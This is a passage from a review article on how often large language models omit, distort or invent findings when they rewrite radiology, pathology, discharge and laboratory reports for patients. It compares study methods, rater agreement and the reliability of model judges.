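| Misleading simplification | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Adds harm | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Too much information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the radiologists preferred the full-length bowel reports because the summaries had more complex terminology and missing information. Terminology is a weak explanation, since the comments on it were the same for lung cancer, where the radiologists preferred the summaries. Missing information is more plausible, since the bowel panel mentioned it nine times and the lung panel never did.

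GPT-4 may have left more out of the bowel reports, or the panel reviewing them may have been stricter about omissions. No radiologist reviewed reports for both cancers, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. An error rate can't be calculated from the comments either, because they were optional and three radiologists could comment on the same mistake.

The individual comments describe specific problems. One summary of a bowel cancer scan left out lymphangitis, which in a patient with cancer often means that the disease has spread through the lymph vessels of the lung. In the lung group, GPT-4 called a liver haemangioma, a harmless knot of blood vessels, a "tumour". This is technically correct, because doctors class haemangiomas as benign tumours, but the radiologist objected that the patient might think it was another cancer. In a third report, GPT-4 described bowel cancer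 that had spread to the lungs as "lung cancer spots", which a patient could easily mistake for a second disease.

Another radiologist found a bowel summary too detailed and questioned whether patients needed to know that their abdominal organs were normal. This radiologist wanted to hear only whether the disease was better or worse, plus any important incidental findings. The patient representatives preferred the full-length versions overall. But they saw only reports that the radiologists had rated highly for factual correctness, so their preference is weak evidence about which format is safer.

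### Open-weight models and GPT-o1

Hospitals with strict privacy rules may not want to send reports to an outside company. They can instead use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes and a hospital can run on its own servers. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. They used 60 fictitious German reports, divided equally between X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. All three model versions dated from June 2024.

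Two radiologists agreed on which versions contained a critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, such as naming primary liver cancer when the report described cancer that had spread to the liver. Of the 60 versions from each model, they found critical errors in six from Mixtral (10%), five from Llama (8.3%) and none from GPT-4o. With a sample of 60, GPT-4o's true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

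The 21 laypeople in the study found Llama's simplified reports about as easy to understand as GPT-4o's, so a hospital that tested its tool only on lay readers could miss the difference in safety. The error rates may also depend on the prompt. Proff and colleagues used the same prompt for every model and note that another might have suited the open-weight models better.

The reports given to the models contained only the reason for the scan and the impression, so there was no findings section from which to drop an incidental finding. The definition of a critical error also focuses on wrong diagnoses and explanations. GPT-4o's result of zero critical errors is therefore much stronger evidence about distortion than about omission.

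*LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of emergency scans by researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They used GPT-o1, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and had three emergency radiologists each evaluate simplified versions of 30 reports. The radiologists rated the version "extremely accurate" or "very accurate" in 69 of the 90 evaluations, and useful for the patient's understanding in 89. Almost a quarter of the evaluations therefore fell short of "very accurate", but nearly all of those still rated the text useful, so usefulness ratings are a weak test for errors. Accuracy ratings are not much better, since a radiologist might mark a version down for a missing finding or for loose wording.

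### Omissions and incidental findings

Studies that record omissions separately tend to find many. Khazanchi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging*, had GPT-4 simplify 93 MRI reports from patients awaiting lower back surgery. A spine surgeon found a major omission in 35% of the simplified reports and a major inaccuracy in 6%. They defined major omissions strictly, including, for example, any failure to describe the severity or location of narrowing at each level of the spine. In one case, the radiologist had described six levels individually, and GPT-4 summarized five of them as having "various degrees of narrowing".

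Khazanchi and colleagues then gave GPT-4 five examples of good simplifications and had it retry the 57 reports on which it had made errors. Major omissions fell from 58% to 7%. The simplified versions grew from 381 to 455 words on average and became about half a school grade harder to read. Some of the improvement may be illusory, because the researchers retested only the reports that had gone badly the first time, and such a group would probably score somewhat better on a second reading anyway. Still, a fall this large suggests that instructions and examples strongly affect how much a model leaves out.

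One of their examples involves a probable incidental finding, a 2.2 mm "indeterminate" lesion in the sacrum, at the base of the spine. The radiologist thought it was possibly a haemangioma and suggested considering a follow-up scan. GPT-4 described "a small area" that was "not clearly identified" and wrote that a follow-up scan was recommended. The surgeon classed this as a minor omission because GPT-4 had left out the word "lesion". The patient would still have learned about the scan, but not that the radiologist thought the lesion was probably harmless.

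Only Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, counted incidental findings as a category of their own. Their tool uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, to produce English and Hindi versions of CT reports for patients with bowel cancer. Two senior radiologists in New Delhi checked 100 reports. They concluded that the tool had kept every cancer finding and every other finding that needed attention, and approved 92% of the reports without changes. But in 39% of the reports it had omitted what the researchers call minor incidental findings:

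| Omitted finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Changes after surgery | 12% |
| Kidney cysts | 9% |
| Enlarged organs | 7% |
| Incidental lung lesions | 6% |
| Benign bone changes | 5% |

Excluding changes after surgery, which are not incidental in the usual sense, the tool dropped an incidental finding from 27% of the reports. Garg and colleagues describe the omissions as intentional because they designed the tool to avoid overloading patients. But the main instructions they list, such as avoiding jargon and starting with the main result, don't specify which incidental findings to drop. The model's output seems to have determined that, and the radiologists later judged the omissions harmless.

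That judgment is easier to accept for a simple kidney cyst than for lung lesions, because bowel cancer often spreads to the lungs. The radiologists may have had good reason to consider these six lesions unimportant, for example if they were obvious old scars, but the category alone doesn't establish that. In another report, the tool left out several places where cancer had spread within the abdomen, and the radiologists approved that version too, for the sake of readability.

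Depending on how it defines an error, a meta-analysis could reasonably record the tool's error rate on the same 100 reports as 3%, 9% or 39%. Three reports contained a factual inaccuracy, nine had some fault in accuracy or wording, and at least 39 lacked something that the radiologist had written down.

Alabed and colleagues, whose search ended before this study appeared, give no separate error rate for incidental findings. Their combined rate of 7.2% also doesn't account for how many source reports contained an incidental finding. Suppose one report in five does, roughly the rate that Dhayihi and colleagues found in emergency abdominal scans. An overall error rate of 7.2% would then be consistent with the model dropping none of the incidental findings or, if every error was a dropped incidental finding, more than a third of them. The true share could be even higher if the raters didn't count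 every such omission as an error.

Some scoring scales don't deduct marks for every omitted finding. Serna and colleagues gave a simplified version full marks for overall accuracy if it captured everything in the report's impression, so it could omit an incidental finding that the radiologist mentioned only in the findings section without losing marks. A version that missed a non-urgent finding in the impression, such as an old rib fracture, could still score 3 out of 5.

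### How far the ratings can be trusted

Side-by-side review is better at finding omissions than asking patients for their opinion, because the rater has the source report. It also produces concrete examples, such as the misread "DD", that developers can use to improve a prompt. The main doubts about this method concern the raters.

Panels of reviewers are usually small. Tang et al. and Khazanchi et al. each relied on one person to judge accuracy, so their error rates partly reflect that person's standards. Studies with large panels have usually covered few reports. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, 50 radiologists rated Arabic versions by three chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The best chatbot averaged only 3.73 out of 5, well below the pooled accuracy score of 4.45, but the study included just five source reports. In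 Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, two neuroradiologists independently checked GPT-4o's versions of 500 brain and spine reports for omissions, hallucinations and imprecise wording, and found low rates of clinically relevant errors.

Raters nearly always know they are reading a machine's work. Jeblick and colleagues told their radiologists this, and Alabed and colleagues note that full masking is difficult because the models have a recognizable style. This knowledge could bias the results in either direction, since a sceptical radiologist may search harder for faults and an enthusiastic one may forgive them. Some raters also have a personal stake in the material. In the study by Proff and colleagues, one of the two radiologists who judged the errors had helped write the source reports. That radiologist knew what each report meant,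 but might have overlooked an ambiguity that would confuse someone else.

Raters agree more in some studies than in others. Alabed and colleagues describe agreement as substantial in six studies and only fair or moderate in two. Another review, *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, cites an agreement score of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the heart MRI study, one expert marked 9 sentences as incorrect or incomplete and the other marked 15.

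When raters disagree this much, the rule for combining their answers can change the result. A team that counts every fault either rater noticed will report a higher rate than one that counts only faults both accept. Proff et al. and Garg et al. had their radiologists settle on a joint verdict, and neither team published how often the two had initially disagreed.

Omissions are also easier to overlook than false statements. A radiologist who knows what a goitre is can spot the error in "infection in their thyroid gland" by reading the simplified version. To notice a missing kidney cyst, the radiologist has to check each item in the source report against the simplified version. A radiologist who skips that step will rate the version as complete. Researchers could measure how often this happens by deliberately removing findings and checking whether the raters notice, but none of these teams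 did so.

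## Error rates in simplified discharge summaries, letters and test results

An imaging report usually covers one scan in one or two hundred words, so a model can simplify it without dropping anything and still produce a short text. A hospital discharge summary covers a whole stay, including the reason for admission, test results, operations, medicines and follow-up, and can run to well over a thousand words. To produce a shorter version, the model has to choose what to leave out. Laboratory and pathology reports are shorter than discharge summaries, but they depend on exact numbers, units and codes.

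### Discharge summaries in New York

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (2024), Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to simplify 50 discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, in the summer of 2023. Doctors on the team spent six weeks refining the prompt through hundreds of versions to get a one-page text in question-and-answer form that a sixth-grader could read. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the average reading grade level fell from 11.0 to 6.2.

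Two resident doctors independently compared each simplified summary with its original, for a total of 100 reviews. In 54 reviews, the doctor rated the summary completely correct. Of the 46 that noted some inaccuracy, 24 concerned an omission, 4 a hallucination and 18 something else. Eighteen reviews raised a safety concern. The pairs of doctors agreed on whether a summary was completely correct only 48% of the time, so the figure of 54 is rough.

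In 56 of the 100 reviews, the doctor rated the summary entirely complete. Reviewers checked only whether it included eight elements that Zaretsky and colleagues had chosen, such as the diagnoses, the procedures and the course of the hospital stay. The team had deliberately excluded diagnostic studies, the part of a discharge summary that lists scans and other tests, so GPT-4 could leave out every test result and still receive the top rating for completeness.

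The exclusion can also remove incidental findings. One reviewer marked a summary as a safety risk partly because it "did not mention 2 nonspecific findings on imaging." The team had cut the originals down to the chosen elements before giving them to GPT-4, and may have removed the two findings then.

Zaretsky and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to the prompt, which asked for short sentences and no more than one page to make the summaries readable. If the page limit were the main cause, summaries of the longest originals should have been the least accurate. The team found no link between the length of the original and accuracy, but with 50 summaries and reviewers who often disagreed, they could easily have missed one.

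### Whether the original makes omissions less serious

Zaretsky and colleagues were more worried about hallucinations than omissions, reasoning that patients can still open the original discharge summary to find anything GPT-4 leaves out.

Their own results don't support that ranking. Reviewers considered only one of the four hallucinations a safety risk. That summary gave chest pain as the reason for admission, although the original never mentioned it. The other 17 safety concerns came from omissions and from the "other" group, which included misleading simplifications. For example, one patient had gone back to taking their usual water pills, but the simplified version made it sound as if their heart had got worse.

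The originals are also hard to use. On a standard checklist for patient materials, they scored 13% for understandability, compared with 81% for GPT-4's versions. Two of the researchers did the scoring, and the checklist is meant for educational leaflets, so a clinical document was bound to score badly. But Steimetz, Mostafidi and colleagues (2024) also note in *Forgotten clientele*, a review of pathology reports for patients, that access to the originals often leaves people confused and stressed. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* makes a similar point about laboratory results, which patient portals usually show in tables designed for clinicians.

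A patient who reads the original report closely enough to find a scan result that the simplified version left out would also notice that the original doesn't mention the chest pain that the simplified version added. The original therefore protects against both omissions and additions, or against neither.

An omission from the patient's copy may do no harm if the family doctor receives the full discharge summary and acts on it. That argument is much weaker for a patient who relies on the simplified version to know what to ask about.

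### Discharge letters and clinic letters

Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025), in *What's Going On With Me*, used a stricter test of completeness. Doctors in Tübingen, Germany, wrote three fictional discharge letters, for patients with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. They included 24 pieces of information that mattered for the patient's safety in each letter, 72 in all. Half were things to know or do, such as "avoid ibuprofen", and half were the reasons, such as "because it can damage your kidneys". A June 2023 version of GPT-4 then rewrote each letter in plain language five times, and two clinicians checked the results.

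Most versions fully included 56 of the 72 items and partly included 5, for example by telling the patient to take one tablet of a drug without giving the dose. Most versions left out the other 11, and none of the 15 letters contained all 72 items. Nine of the 11 missing items were reasons. Six concerned preventing complications, a category that includes interactions between foods and medicines.

The plain letters had fewer sentences than the originals (about 56 instead of 92), but the sentences were nearly twice as long, so the total length was probably similar. GPT-4 still left things out, and about a quarter of the sentences were its own additions.

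The material GPT-4 added was the least reliable part of the simplified letters. The clinicians found 31 medically incorrect sentences among the 787 they could judge, and 22 of the 31 contained information GPT-4 had added. About 11% of the added medical sentences were wrong, compared with about 1.5% of the rest. But the additions also included explanations that patients need. The original letters used medical terms in 165 sentences and explained none of them, while GPT-4 explained about 92% of the terms it kept.

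One error in a simplified letter could easily mislead a patient about a test. The original said that an ultrasound of the pancreas "showed no signs of a mass." GPT-4 told the patient that doctors had checked the pancreas for "any issues" and found none, which wrongly implies that the ultrasound ruled out every problem rather than just a mass.

Cork and Hopcroft (2025) report a much better result in *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*. They collected 23 fictional letters from British hospital consultants in eight specialties and had ChatGPT-4 rewrite them for a patient of average reading ability. A clinician circled the clinical information in both versions of each letter and found nothing missing or invented.

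The prompt set no word limit or reading grade, and the average letter grew from 244 words to 348. Scores on four of five readability formulas did not improve significantly, but 15 patient representatives rated their overall understanding of the simplified letters at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for the originals. A developer who judged the tool by its reading grade would probably have rejected it.

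The result fits the idea that models omit less when their output can be longer, but it doesn't prove it. The original letters were short, and only one clinician is described as checking them. Even if that clinician missed nothing, 23 letters without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

Small open-weight models may do worse. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six that a Swiss hospital could run on its own computers, including Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. Each model wrote patient-friendly versions of 14 French discharge letters. Two clinicians were fairly satisfied with the diagnoses and completeness but rated the treatment plans and patient instructions below neutral. None of the models made the letters more readable.

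### Emergency summaries written for clinicians

Shortening a text can cause omissions even when nobody asks for plain language. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. They told it to write as an emergency physician and to add nothing. The median length fell from about 800 words to 235. The output was a clinical summary at a tenth-grade reading level, so the study's error rates don't apply directly to simplified reports.

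Emergency doctors found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Only a third had no errors. Eight of the omissions concerned imaging, and one summary left out every radiology result.

The hallucination rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because identifying details had been removed from the notes and GPT-4 filled in the gaps. This accounts for 15 of the 48 hallucinations. Another 24 concerned follow-up appointments, follow-up instructions or when to return to the emergency department. Paschali and colleagues found the same tendency to invent follow-up in plain-language summaries of imaging reports.

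Most of the errors were minor. An emergency physician scored each one for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Omissions scored slightly higher than hallucinations (0.67 versus 0.42), which is further evidence that omissions are not the lesser problem. But the worst error was a hallucination. GPT-4 filled a gap in a migraine patient's notes by writing that the patient had vertigo, probably due to a stroke.

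### Laboratory results

A model must keep the test name, value, unit and reference range of a laboratory result together. The reference range is the range of values the laboratory expects in healthy people. It differs between laboratories, and a healthy person's result can fall slightly outside it.

In *MedRepBench*, Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how often models correctly copied these parts from images of Chinese medical reports, including phone photographs and screenshots. They tested only openly available models, and the table gives results for two of the strongest. "Extracted text" means that separate software had already read the words and numbers off the page.

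| Model and input | Value | Unit | Reference range | Normal or abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, image only | 72.3% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, image and extracted text | 87.4% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, extracted text only | 88.8% | 90.8% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

On a blood panel with 20 tests, even the best of these rates would leave about two values missing or wrong. Llama, given only an image, would omit or misreport five or six. The models misread small print, mixed up columns and missed the marks that flag abnormal results. The scores for extracted text may be somewhat too high, because Shang and colleagues used another DeepSeek model to build their answer key from extracted text.

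These figures measure only copying, the first step in explaining a result. Shang and colleagues also had the image-reading models write explanations for patients, and a model judge scored them. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoided severe errors and unsupported medical claims in 68% of its explanations. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 88% of 60 sampled cases. Newer commercial models probably read images better, but a patient who photographs a printout should still check that the chatbot read the numbers correctly.

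A model can also copy a value correctly and still give the wrong normal range for it. One letter in the study by Eisinger and colleagues correctly gave a patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as 14.1%, but put the upper limit of normal at 6% instead of 5.7%. The mistake made no difference for this patient, but it would make a slightly raised result of 5.8% look normal.

Other models instead overstate abnormal results. *LLMonFHIR* describes an app that answers patients' questions about their own health records. When physicians tested it, its answers about laboratory results varied most in quality, with scores from 0 to 5. The app sometimes failed to retrieve the relevant results, and sometimes described a value barely outside the range as far too high. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* cites an earlier figure of 31% for ChatGPT's tendency to overestimate when answering questions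 about laboratory results.

The most worrying failure is omitting an abnormal value. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a model the details of a published cancer case and asked it to explain the laboratory findings. The model identified most of the results but didn't mention a very high lactate level, a sign that the body's tissues may be short of oxygen.

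### Long check-up reports

In *Checkup2Action*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 reports from routine health check-ups, which combine laboratory results with imaging and average 13 pages. Physicians listed the issues in each report that deserved the patient's attention, about six on average. Models from 2025 then wrote a set of "action cards", each describing one issue, which department the patient should see and how soon.

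Gemini 3 Pro raised 60% of the physicians' issues, GPT-5.1 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 42%. These rates understate how many issues the models covered, because software matched cards to issues by comparing their wording. The prompt had forbidden the models to name a diagnosis, but the physicians sometimes did, so a card about a high blood sugar reading might not match an issue that a physician had called diabetes.

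When Xiang and colleagues removed the ban on diagnoses and treatment advice, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 53% to 83%. Some of that gain must come from closer wording and some from issues it had previously left out, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Even at 83%, the patient would miss about one issue per report. The change also made GPT-5.1 overstate its conclusions. From a report of a lung nodule, a slightly raised tumour marker and a family history, it wrote "highly suspicious early-stage lung cancer". With the ban in place, it had described the same findings and recommended another scan and a specialist.

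Three physicians reviewed the cards for 500 reports and judged 84% of the outputs fully reasonable. They assessed the urgency, department, timing and safety of the advice, so a set of cards could be judged fully reasonable without covering every issue.

GPT-5.1's coverage of issues was 8 percentage points lower when it received only the extracted text, without images of the pages. Patients who copy text out of a long report may lose the table layout and the arrows that mark abnormal results.

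### Pathology reports and cancer stage

A pathologist examines tissue from a biopsy or operation, and the report often determines a cancer patient's treatment. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Pathology Reports* (2024), Steimetz, Minkowitz and colleagues had two 2023 chatbots, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, simplify 1,134 reports from a Brooklyn hospital. *Stratifying Errors in Anthropic's Chatbot Claude–Simplified Pathology Reports* (2025), by Steimetz and others, describes a similar test of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model.

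| Model | Reports with any error | Reports with a significant error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Bard | 12.4% | 3.4% |

The rates for GPT-4 and Claude are lower than the 7.2% that Alabed and colleagues calculated for imaging reports, but the methods differ. Pathologists evaluated only the reports that a first pair of reviewers had flagged, so the count excludes any errors that both reviewers missed. Steimetz and colleagues looked mainly for wrong statements and had no separate category for omissions. They also classed as minor some errors that a patient might consider more serious, such as a wrong tumour size or a wrong number of cancerous lymph nodes.

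The researchers asked GPT-4 and Bard directly for the cancer stage, which describes how far a cancer has spread, in each report. Of the 97 reports that gave a stage, GPT-4 stated it correctly for 93 and Bard for 89. When the report gave no stage, Bard invented one in 122 cases and GPT-4 in 5.

The most common mistake by both chatbots, which Claude also made, was to treat "pNx" as if it were "pN0". "pN0" means that the pathologist examined lymph nodes and found no cancer in them, while "pNx" means that there were no lymph nodes to examine. The chatbots therefore told patients that their lymph nodes were clear when none had been examined.

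As with the pancreas ultrasound, GPT-4 wrongly presented a limit of the test as reassuring when it simplified a bladder cancer report for the patient. The pathologist had found no muscle in the sample, which leaves open whether the cancer has grown into the muscle. GPT-4 wrote that the cancer "likely didn't get that deep" and that the report was "mostly good news". The reviewers classed this as a partial error, although surgeons often operate again in such cases to get a deeper sample.

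In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT* (Khanmammadova, Gevorkyan and colleagues, 2025), nine urologists rated 50 reports simplified by the older ChatGPT 3.5. In 92% of their ratings of biopsy reports, they agreed that it had correctly explained the Gleason grade, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks. For reports on removed prostates, they agreed in only 78% of ratings that it had correctly explained the surgical margins, which show whether cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue and might remain in the body. They were still willing to use such reports in 99% of ratings. The paper cites another study in which urologists judged every simplified report accurate but saw a potential for severe harm in 20% of them.

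Patients and pathologists can judge the same summary very differently. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Patient Comprehension and Risk Perception*, Franco, Leussa and colleagues (2026) showed 208 patients and 33 pathologists ChatGPT's summary of a colonoscopy pathology report. Of the patients, 83% found it helpful, but 36% of the pathologists said it omitted key details and 26% said it was misleading. ChatGPT rated the findings 6 out of 10 for concern, while the pathologists' average rating was 2.75. Because everyone judged a single summary, these percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors.

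### How often clinicians leave things out

A model's error rate is more informative when compared with a person's on the same task. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues had seven British family doctors write 70 realistic but fictional patient records. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarized every record in about 100 words, for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors from the group then rated both summaries.

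The doctors' summaries were more likely than GPT-4's to omit important information. GPT-4's summaries contained 11 inaccuracies and the doctors' contained 12. The doctors scored slightly higher overall, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, partly because they were better at leaving out what didn't matter. Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 92% of cases for the doctors and 41% for GPT-4. GPT-4 may have omitted important information less often simply because it was less selective.

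The raters did not know who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores. All seven doctors also co-authored the study.

Physicians' summaries of pathology reports were also incomplete. Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* describes a study of 94 patients with lung cancer, in which oncologists consistently rated the AI summaries more complete than those physicians had written earlier.

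Both comparisons used summaries written for clinicians. A doctor writing for a patient may leave out more to keep the text simple, or less because the patient has no other source. Zaretsky and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group of plain-language discharge summaries written by humans. Without one, the 24 omissions in their study don't establish whether GPT-4 did worse than a busy doctor would have.

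## Experiments that change the report and watch the summary

Clinicians who compare a simplified report with its source can count only the errors they notice. Researchers can avoid this limit by changing a detail in the report, such as "mild" to "severe", having a model summarize both versions, and checking whether the summaries differ in the same way. If both summaries mention only "some thickening", the patient can't tell whether the problem is mild or severe.

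Machine-learning researchers call this adversarial testing, because the tester designs inputs to expose a model's weaknesses. Paschali and colleagues at Stanford University applied it to patient-friendly summaries of CT and MRI reports.

### Altering the reports

The team collected the impressions of 13,801 reports from three public datasets, covering abdominal CT, chest CT, and MRI of the brain, spine and other areas. Software extracted medical terms and proposed replacements that were related in meaning but not synonyms. After a radiologist reviewed these, the team had a dictionary of 247 terms with about four replacements each. The terms include diseases, body parts, locations, descriptors such as "mild", and nine expressions of the radiologist's confidence. The software altered measurements separately, for example from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm.

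The team replaced terms at three levels. Level 1 changed one term, level 2 changed two terms in each of two categories, and level 3 changed four terms in each of four categories, or up to 16. The chest impressions averaged 64 words, so a level 3 edit could change about a quarter of the text.

The other type of edit removed text. Radiologists often number the points in an impression, and the software deleted either the point with the most medical terms or up to three such points. If an impression had only one point, the software deleted a sentence or a single term.

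The team then picked 100 reports at random from each dataset. Six models summarized the original and altered impressions using two prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a patient-friendly summary. The other was an instruction to act as a medical communication specialist, explain medical terms and avoid needlessly alarming language. With five altered versions of each report, this produced 18,000 pairs of summaries (300 reports × 6 models × 2 prompts × 5 edits).

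### Scoring the summaries with a model judge

The team used GPT-5, a 2025 model, as the judge. GPT-5 first listed each finding in a fixed form, recording the condition, location, severity, certainty and any alternative diagnoses. It then compared these lists with the summary of the altered report and assessed whether the summary preserved the unaltered facts, whether it reflected the edits fully, partly or not at all, whether it kept the radiologist's level of certainty, and whether it added anything.

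In the paper's main example, the original impression reads "Mild gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis" (inflammation of the gallbladder). The team changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". The new patient summary described the thickening as severe and inflammation as something that "cannot be ruled out". It received full marks because it mentioned the thickened wall, reflected both edits, matched the new level of certainty and added nothing.

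Other summaries did well on one question and badly on another. When the team changed "mild" swelling in some lymph nodes to "marked", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". The judge scored this as faithful but gave it zero on whether it reflected the edit. In another report, the team changed blood clots in both lungs to clots in one lung. Llama 3.3 followed the change but put the clots in "the smaller airways" instead of the blood vessels.

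The judge's form has no field for a finding's size or recommended follow-up. These details matter most for an incidental lung nodule, yet a summary could leave out "7 mm" or the repeat scan without losing marks.

### Faithfulness and hallucination rates

The table shows results for the three models with the highest faithfulness scores. Each range covers the two prompts, except in the last column, where Claude and MedGemma (an open-weight medical model from Google) share one combined range.

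| Model | Faithful, terms replaced | Faithful, points removed | Hallucination, terms replaced | Hallucination, points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 85–86% | 94–95% | 28–30% | 14–18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70–76% | 88–91% | 35–36% | 23–28% |
| MedGemma | 67–71% | 83–87% | 41–42% | 23–28% |

The two smallest models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, were faithful in fewer than half of their summaries after term replacement and hallucinated in 61% to 71% of them. The choice of prompt made little difference on average. The detailed prompt made Claude more faithful but made Qwen 3 worse on all four questions.

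The edits seem to have caused some of the hallucinations. Across the six models, the odds of a hallucination were nearly twice as high at level 3 as at level 1. The team scored only summaries of altered reports, so it didn't measure the hallucination rate for unaltered ones. GPT-5 mini's rate of 14% to 18% after text was removed is probably the nearest estimate, since the remaining text was still the radiologist's own.

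After term replacement, GPT-5 mini fully reflected the edits in about 40% of its summaries and partly reflected them in another 42% to 43%. A summary that reflected 15 of 16 edits would count as partial, so these figures make the problem sound worse than it is, and the miss rates for individual terms are more useful.

### Which details the summaries missed

| Category of replaced term | Missed by GPT-5 mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
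|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Pathology | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Models probably preserve pathology terms best because it is hard to summarize a finding without naming the condition. A sentence still reads well without "substantial" or "adjacent". GPT-5 mini missed 23.7% of edits involving "substantial" and 26.9% of those involving "adjacent".

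The worst result was for edits involving the word "suspicious". GPT-5 mini missed 24 of 46, and Claude missed 27. With so few cases, GPT-5 mini's true miss rate could be between about 38% and 66%. Paschali and colleagues class "suspicious" as a descriptor, but in a phrase such as "suspicious for cancer" it gives the patient the reason the next test matters.

Some of these misses may be artefacts of the scoring. The judge listed the changes it found between the two summaries, and software searched that list for the terms the team had replaced, allowing only for plurals and similar variations. If the judge described a change from "suspicious" to "benign" as "worrying to harmless", the software would record a miss. But the judge's prompt included the list of edits, which made matching words more likely. Paraphrasing also doesn't easily explain why pathology terms were missed least often, since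 a summary for patients has to put those into plain language too.

### Types of hallucination

The team classified 100 hallucinations by hand. Besides the 45 unsupported follow-up recommendations and the 15 pieces of added reasoning, these included 12 added expressions of confidence, 11 added details, 9 invented descriptors and 6 invented locations. The follow-up category doesn't distinguish an unsupported recommendation for a scan from a general suggestion to see a doctor, which would matter much less.

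All 100 came from GPT-5 mini's summaries with the one-sentence prompt. Two radiologists in training and the GPT-5 judge had each assessed 105 of these summaries, and at least two of the three found a hallucination in 66 of them (63%). In the main experiment, the judge alone found hallucinations in 30% of summaries from the same model and prompt after term replacement, and in 18% after removal. The radiologists therefore probably counted additions that the judge had accepted.

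The judge's instructions may explain some of this difference. They defined a hallucination as something absent from all three of the other texts, one of which was the model's summary of the original report. If GPT-5 mini added the same follow-up advice to both summaries, the judge could therefore not count it as a hallucination. The judge's rates may understate how often models give patients advice that their radiologist did not give.

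### How well the judge and radiologists agreed

Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score. For any one answer, such as "faithful",

F1 = 2 × both / (A + B)

where A and B are the numbers of summaries to which each rater gave that answer, and "both" is the number to which they both gave it. The team averaged this score over the possible answers to each question, so 1 means perfect agreement.

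| Question | GPT-5 and radiologist A | GPT-5 and radiologist B | Radiologists A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered facts preserved | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Certainty preserved | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Edits reflected | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The judge agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but on the three questions with two possible answers, the radiologists agreed little more than chance would predict. If two raters each call a random 80% of summaries faithful, they will both say "faithful" for 64% of summaries, which gives an F1 of 0.8 for that answer, and both say "unfaithful" for 4%, which gives 0.2. The average is 0.5. The radiologists did better on whether a summary reflected the edits, which had three possible answers, so random raters would score about 0.33. For that question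 they also had the list of altered terms.

Agreement this low makes it impossible to say how accurate the judge is. If it disagrees with one radiologist about a summary, the other radiologist may well disagree with that radiologist too. Paschali and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task being subjective, since it requires balancing accuracy against readability, and plan to train raters more closely.

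Averages over thousands of summaries can still be informative if the judge's mistakes don't favour one model. To check this, the team repeated the scoring with MedGemma as the judge. MedGemma placed Qwen 3 among the three most faithful models, while GPT-5 had placed it among the bottom two, though the team describes the rankings as consistent. MedGemma also ranked its own summaries first. It agreed less with the radiologists overall (0.39, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5), so GPT-5's ranking is more credible. Both judges found that the summaries missed anatomy terms, descriptors and certainty wording more often than pathology terms, which makes that pattern more reliable than any single rate.

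### What the planted edits leave untested

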